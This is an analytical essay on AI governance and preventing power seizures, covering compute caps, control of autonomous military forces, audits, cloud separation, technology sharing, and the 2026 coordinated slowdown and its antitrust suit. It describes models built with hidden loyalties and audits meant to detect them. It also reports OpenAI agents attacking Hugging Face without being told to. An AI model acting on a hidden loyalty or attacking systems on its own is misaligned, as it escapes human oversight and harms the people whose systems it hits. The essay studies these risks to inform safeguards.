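One way to divide control of armed force is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines and make senior officers act through them. If 100 officers control 100 machines each, a general who wants 3,000 for a coup has to win over 30 officers, any of whom might refuse or report him. Another way is to let large groups of machines act together only after several people approve the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. If four of seven officials must approve, an official plotting a coup has to win over three of the others.

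Both methods restore some of the human consent that automation would remove, but they slow decisions. An enemy who killed or cut off four of the seven officials could also paralyse the force. The army would probably want exceptions for emergencies, and a head of state planning a coup could declare an emergency to use them. The approvers also need secure jobs, because a president who can replace them at will effectively controls every vote.

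Forethought also suggests an off-switch that humans can operate remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. The switch would need similar protection, since a plotter who controlled it could turn off the loyal machines. A more speculative proposal would stop autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any human insurrection to human soldiers. This would preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders when it matters most, but only if the country still had enough soldiers.

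### A lawful share in the wrong hands

Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious security threat to a developer, but a cap on compute would not restrain them within their own company. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access to the best model and assign extra chips to his own project. Once AI systems did most of the research, few employees would be left to notice such abuses.

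A smaller share of computing power might not be much of an obstacle to a coup either. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if the systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If a cap cut that project's computing power by 90%, it could still run between 100 million and 1 billion copies. The estimate is very speculative. But if it is even roughly right, one executive would still have an enormous AI workforce under a cap, so the cap's main benefit would be that other companies had comparable ones.

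A head of state could get around an ownership cap without owning any compute. If five companies each have a fifth of the compute and the government buys AI from all of them, the head of state may be able to direct all five systems, even though every company complies with the cap.

Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. This access can reveal tampering that would not show in the finished model's behaviour. Developers should also divide the work among separate teams and have several people review the code. Storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places would let them detect later changes to the model, but not tampering during training.

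Auditors may fail if their own AI is weaker than the developer's. A compute cap could help, because competitors with similar resources are more likely to have AI good enough to examine each other's models. In high-stakes uses, one developer's systems could also monitor another's.

Rules on how governments use AI deal more directly with the risk of a coup by a head of state. Forethought proposes that government AI should follow the law and not serve a party or an official's private interests. It wants these limits in suppliers' contracts as well as in government policy, because a government can't change a contract on its own. But a government can threaten a supplier or switch to one that demands less, so contracts protect best when several suppliers insist on the same terms.

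Somebody also has to settle disputes about what the rules mean. If an AI system follows the drafters' intentions, the drafters gain a dangerous amount of power. If it always defers to a committee, the committee could order a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, and mainly recommends testing models on as many unusual cases as possible before deployment.

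Shared access would stop an executive or president from having abilities that nobody else could match. Forethought proposes giving auditors and many employees access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could build a hidden loyalty into an AI that was too sophisticated for the others to find. It also proposes sharing strategic advice widely, including with all political parties. It would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities instead of spreading them widely.

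Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But it argues that other powerful people would have reasons to defend them, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Nobody has tested the second claim for AI, but if it is right, even imperfect safeguards could prevent a good share of attempts.

### Claude Mythos and exclusive access

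Exclusive access went from a forecast to a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks and could discover and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic first limited it to its own staff and a few customers. Through Project Glasswing, it then gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase so they could strengthen their defences. The programme closely matches Forethought's advice to give hacking capabilities to defenders first.

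Some people who discussed the release of Mythos argued that such a model makes a coup more plausible because fewer people, with less expertise, could disrupt vital systems at a critical moment. This argument is reasonable for attacks on communications or electricity, but Mythos is weaker evidence for the scenario in which hackers hijack a robot army, because no country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines.

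Critics also worried that Glasswing let a private company decide whose systems to protect and whom to trust with a dangerous tool. No public body had set the criteria, though Anthropic may have chosen well. A 10 percent compute cap would have made no difference, since Anthropic used only about 6 percent of the world total at the end of 2025 and owned far less. A company with a modest share of the world's chips can still have a capability that almost nobody else has.

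### Dividing a force that one supplier already dominates

Enforcing a cap could provoke a power seizure, because an organisation that expects to lose its position may act while it still can. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and the chief executive orders his robots to build an army of small drones and takes over the country. The scenario is fictional, but it resembles De Bruin's finding that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a rival to the army.

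A government could reduce this danger by keeping the dominant supplier's existing machines and buying all new ones from its competitors. If one company has supplied all 10,000 machines and its competitors supply the next 15,000, its share falls to 40 percent without a forced sale. But the company's machines would still make up more than half the force until its competitors had delivered 10,000, and the company would know during that time that its power was shrinking.

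## Alternatives to caps: shared access, open competition and a single AI project

A cap limits how much critical infrastructure or AI computing power each company may control, in the hope that several companies will restrain one another. Some writers would rather keep cloud companies out of AI development, or make the leading companies share their technology. Some think competition already disperses power well enough. Others want fewer AI developers, because each additional one could join a race, cause an accident or help a terrorist. These views came into conflict in the autumn of 2026, when the leading AI companies asked to slow down together.

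### Separating cloud companies from AI developers

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania divide the industry into four layers, from the bottom up: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Companies in the upper layers depend on those below, so a cloud company that also develops models competes with some of its customers. It can give its own models the best chips, charge those customers more, copy their products or refuse to serve them. Fees for moving data elsewhere and multiyear contracts make it expensive for them to leave.

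Perhaps their most important proposal is the structural separation of cloud computing from the layers above it. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its AI models. The separated cloud company would have no models of its own to favour, and would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity.

Separation could do more than a size limit because it removes the motive for abuse. Under a 20 percent cap, Google could still rent chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Sitaraman and Narechania also think separation is easier to police than rules on conduct, since a company breaks the rule by being in the forbidden business. A regulator would not need to estimate the world's compute, but it would still need an attribution rule to decide whether a cloud company with a large stake in a developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, counts as being in both businesses.

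An equal-access duty is a milder alternative. It lets the company keep both businesses but requires it to treat outside developers as it treats its own, at public and uniform prices. Suppose a chip costs a cloud company $1.50 an hour to run, and the company charges everyone $3, including its own model division. An outside developer that uses 100 million chip-hours pays $300 million. The division pays the same amount for the same use, but half of that is profit for the parent company, so the parent's cost is $150 million. Equal prices can leave the outside developer at a serious disadvantage unless a regulator also sets the price, as regulators have done in some other industries.

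Interoperability rules make it easier to switch cloud providers. A developer might train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's. Sitaraman and Narechania compare these rules to the one that lets people keep their phone number when they change phone companies. They also suggest a public option, government-provided computing power that competes with private clouds at a set price.

| Rule | What Google would have to do | What the rule would still allow |
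|---|---|---|
| 20 percent cap | Give up about a million H100-equivalents | Google could favour its own models over its customers' |
| Structural separation | Give up its cloud business or its models | The cloud company could grow to any size |
| Equal access | Serve outside developers on the same terms as its own | Google could charge everyone a high price |
| Interoperability | Help customers move to another cloud | Google could keep both businesses and any number of chips |
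| Public cloud | Nothing | Google could overcharge customers too large for the public cloud |

The effect of a public cloud would depend on its size. One with 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent of the compute sold by the end of 2025, would be very useful to universities and start-ups. But it would have about a sixth of the compute Anthropic alone was using, so it could do little to hold down prices for the largest developers. A public cloud would also give officials a say in who received computing power.

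Their longer article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argues for rules set in advance instead of antitrust suits. A suit can take years and deals with one company's conduct at a time, and American courts have narrowed the relevant law over the past forty years. The article rejects the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the layers and their leading companies have stayed fairly stable even as the models improved. Waiting would give those companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as business.

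If the aim is to prevent a power seizure, the programme's weakness is that a supplier can treat all its customers equally and still control the whole supply. A single company could own every AI chip in the world and comply by building no models and charging everybody the same price. Its managers could still threaten to cut off the service, and anyone who took over the company would control all the chips. Separation would also make every developer rent its computing power, leaving developers as dependent on their suppliers as Ukraine's army was on SpaceX. A cap on the cloud companies' size would reduce that danger, so separation may work better alongside a cap than instead of one.

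Open access also makes it harder to prevent misuse, because a cloud company that has to serve everyone has to serve people with dangerous plans, unless the law makes exceptions. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest that licensing rules could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. That seems sensible, but someone would then have to decide which customers to refuse.

### Making companies share their technology

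Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin instead proposed, in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, that governments and the public require the spread of technology so that others can catch up with a leader. This would not directly limit the leader's size.

Buterin argues that economies of scale let large organisations grow at a slightly higher percentage rate than small ones, so the ratio between them keeps increasing. Historically, two forces worked against this. Large organisations became slow and wasteful, and their knowledge leaked out as employees left and competitors copied their products. Buterin thinks both forces are weakening. Automation makes large organisations easier to run, and a company can now let millions of people use a product over the internet without letting any of them study or change it.

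A simple model shows how much copying can matter. Suppose a leader has twice its rival's technological ability, and the ratio of their abilities would grow by a fraction a each year without copying. At the end of each year, the rival closes a share s of the gap by copying. The ratio then settles at (1 + a/s)/(1 + a). The table uses a = 1/15, which corresponds to the leader improving by 60 percent a year and the rival by 50 percent.

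| Share of the gap the rival closes each year | Where the leader's advantage settles |
|---|---|
| None | It grows without limit |
| 2 percent | About 4.1 to 1 |
| 5 percent | About 2.2 to 1 |
| 10 percent | About 1.6 to 1 |

Even modest copying stops the lead from growing forever, but the faster the leader pulls away, the more copying the rival needs to hold the lead at a given ratio. If a were one third, the rival would have to close 20 percent of the gap each year to hold the ratio at two to one, compared with about 6 percent in the slower case.

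Buterin's ways to speed up copying include the European Union's rule that phones must use a standard charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that require anyone who builds on open code to publish their own. He also suggests a tax that is higher for more closed products and zero if the maker shares the technology with the world. Another method is adversarial interoperability, which means connecting a new product, such as an independent app for reading a social network, to a dominant company's service without its permission.

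He claims that required sharing restrains states as well as companies. A wealth tax can reduce a billionaire's power, but it does nothing about an authoritarian government and gives the taxing government more money. With required sharing, a group of countries could let a foreign company or government trade and grow with them only if it shares important technology at a reasonable pace.

This is an advantage over a cap on companies, but the claim is only partly convincing. Governments would have to pass the taxes and enforce the standards, and they would surely exempt their own military AI. A government strong enough to ignore its neighbours could also refuse the bargain. The method would work best on companies and small states that depend on trade, which are not the most dangerous of those that might seize power.

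Sharing knowledge doesn't give others access to chips either. Sitaraman and Narechania doubt that open models can break up the industry, because anyone who runs one still needs hardware and cloud services from the same few companies. They add that dominant technology companies have previously used open software to entrench themselves. The gap between open and closed models is already fairly small without any mandate. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trail the best closed American models by just over four months.

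The other serious objection is misuse. A model that can find software flaws on its own helps attackers as well as defenders, and nobody can recall its weights after publication. Buterin proposes investing heavily in defensive technology, such as secure software and protection against disease, so that the world can tolerate many capable actors. This may work against some threats, but the defences may not be ready before the dangerous models are.

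### Relying on competition

Adam Thierer objects to government control of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. Thierer treats both as forms of nationalisation. He calls full public ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation.

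He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, and that markets solve this problem by letting many companies try and fail. If the government part-owned the leading companies, officials would help decide which products to develop and which firms to support, and would have a reason to protect the government's investment from newcomers. He also sees dangers to free speech, because AI systems increasingly carry information. He would address harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

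Events in 2026 give some support to his fear of officials. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

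But this is also the best reply to Thierer. The government had passed no general law on frontier AI, and officials used powers designed for other purposes to control it anyway. Leaving an industry unregulated doesn't keep it free of political pressure. A fixed statutory limit that officials couldn't waive could leave them with less discretion than having no statute.

The evidence that competition disperses power is also mixed. It is fairly good for models, where no developer accounts for most of the use and followers are only a few months behind, but poor for compute, where the five largest owners' combined share has grown despite fierce competition. One competitor can also win, perhaps permanently if AI systems begin to speed up their own development.

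### One project, or a few under close supervision

The argument for concentrating control is that having too many capable actors is dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from simple materials, and a few people would use one even if almost everyone else behaved well.

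Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. The general remedies are much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such powers could lead to tyranny.

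The number of organisations with dangerous models matters because small risks add up. Suppose each has an independent 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe through misuse, theft or accident.

| Organisations with the model | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 | 2 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |

These numbers are invented, but they show that hard caps conflict with safety much less than open publication does, because a 20 percent cap requires only five holders rather than a thousand. The first row also omits the danger that a sole developer uses its position to take power. If that danger were 1 percent a year with one developer and close to zero with five, the total annual risk would be about 1.1 percent with one and 0.5 percent with five. The case for a single project therefore depends on trusting its leaders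 and the institutions around them.

Forethought examined a less extreme version in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Merging the Western developers would end the race between them, and the combined project could move more carefully and get more government help in keeping spies out. But it might intensify the race with China, which could see it as a military programme, and it would be a more valuable target for theft. Forethought found the effects on racing and security unclear.

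Forethought was more confident about the effect on power. Several projects compete for customers, which spreads access to advanced AI and gives outsiders more than one supplier to bargain with. A single project could withhold its best systems from everyone, and its few leaders would have no domestic rival. Forethought tentatively concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good. Strict security rules for several projects could provide some of the benefits of a merger.

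The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further in its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to operate under supervision. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better algorithms could otherwise make a small run dangerous.

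These are absolute caps, but their purpose is not to spread power. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A thousand of them would take about a month to reach the treaty's limit, and 16 would take about five years. A company at a 5 percent share cap, with a million H100-equivalents, would have enough computing power to reach it in about 40 minutes. A share cap would let many companies do training that the treaty forbids, but the treaty could let one government own every chip in the world if it kept them in supervised buildings and used them only for permitted work.

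The main objection to the case for concentration is the danger of lock-in that 80,000 Hours describes. The leaders of a single project might turn out to be dishonest or wrong, and by then it might be impossible to replace them. The remedies that 80,000 Hours favours also suggest that there are options between a single closed project and fully open release. Outsiders can have access to a powerful system, and the public can learn how its developer behaves, without anyone publishing the weights. A few developers who watch one another might avoid most of the misuse that comes with thousands of developers, though they could still race each other.

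### The coordinated slowdown of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly supported the idea within hours.

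Amodei's argument was about loss of control. AI had begun to help build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought one or two extra years before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

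Nick Frosst, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, money and customers, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, feared that it would force smaller rivals to sell themselves to a leading company or close. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* noted that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which raises a question about Accenture's independence.

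A slowdown can entrench the leaders or help followers catch up, depending on whom it covers. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best. If every developer stops for three months, the institute is still six months behind, and the leaders have three more months to sell the better product. If only the leaders stop, the gap falls to three months. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would therefore help followers catch up, at least until they reached that level.

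But Amodei also wanted to keep China behind, so he combined the slowdown with tighter controls on chips and measures against copying models. Mozilla estimated that if only the leading American developers paused for three months, open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, would come within about five weeks of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily called the plan a "club" that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A slowdown can hardly preserve the leading developers' advantage over Chinese competitors without also preserving it over other competitors, unless the rules treat the two groups differently.

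The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a formal model of a two-player AI race, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four variables: how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, what losing control of AI would cost, and how likely the prize is to exist. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other won't, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the last case, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of danger with China might do more to bring about a slowdown than export controls.

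According to the article, a speed limit is also much harder to verify than a quantity. Amodei compared his proposed limit on self-improvement to the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles, but satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks the same as one that is answering questions. This gives caps on chips an advantage over limits on the pace of progress. However, a share cap wouldn't necessarily slow progress, because five companies with a fifth of the chips each could race as hard as before.

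### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs didn't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Public statements of support on the same day don't by themselves prove an agreement, but the suit also cited a joint statement that senior employees signed in July.

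Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies still approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the bid "moat-digging".

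Officials of both parties doubted that the companies needed an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks.

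That precedent covers only the easier part of the problem. Two developers who tell each other about a way to steal model weights both become safer, and neither has to sell less. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, customers lose a choice that competition would have given them. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

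The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed unnamed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that defence.

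A law that directly limits every company avoids most of this difficulty, because the companies obey a public rule instead of making a private agreement. If the five largest owners of computing power agreed among themselves to stop at 20 percent each, much as GHash.io once invited other mining pools to limit their shares, they might face a suit like the one over the slowdown, but the risk would be much lower if Congress set the cap.

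*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research group, proposes giving companies antitrust protection to cooperate on safety and on preventing theft. In return, they would have to publish the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. The leaders could coordinate while everyone else caught up. This is a good answer to the concern that cooperation would entrench the leaders, but it relies on models that are strong enough to be worth having and safe enough to publish. The institute admits that the range of such models may be narrow, and it could disappear as models improve.

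### From voluntary promises to proposed laws

The developers signed a voluntary accord to police themselves at the White House on 29 September. On 30 November they made new appeals. Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments and audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next, and government power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

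Anthropic chose on its own to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The plaintiffs accept this kind of decision, but the company loses part of its lead if others carry on. This also shows why Amodei now prefers legislation, which would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If assessments and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue at $50 billion a year, but half at $100 million. A high threshold would spare small companies this cost, but it would miss dangerous uses of smaller models.

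Other politicians thought the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but their plans were unsettled. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

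Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would both require safety tests and encourage competition. A single agency could notice when a safety rule was about to eliminate smaller developers, and could raise the rule's threshold or share the cost. But it would also have to decide how many developers of dangerous AI the country should have, and every company it regulated would have a strong interest in that decision.
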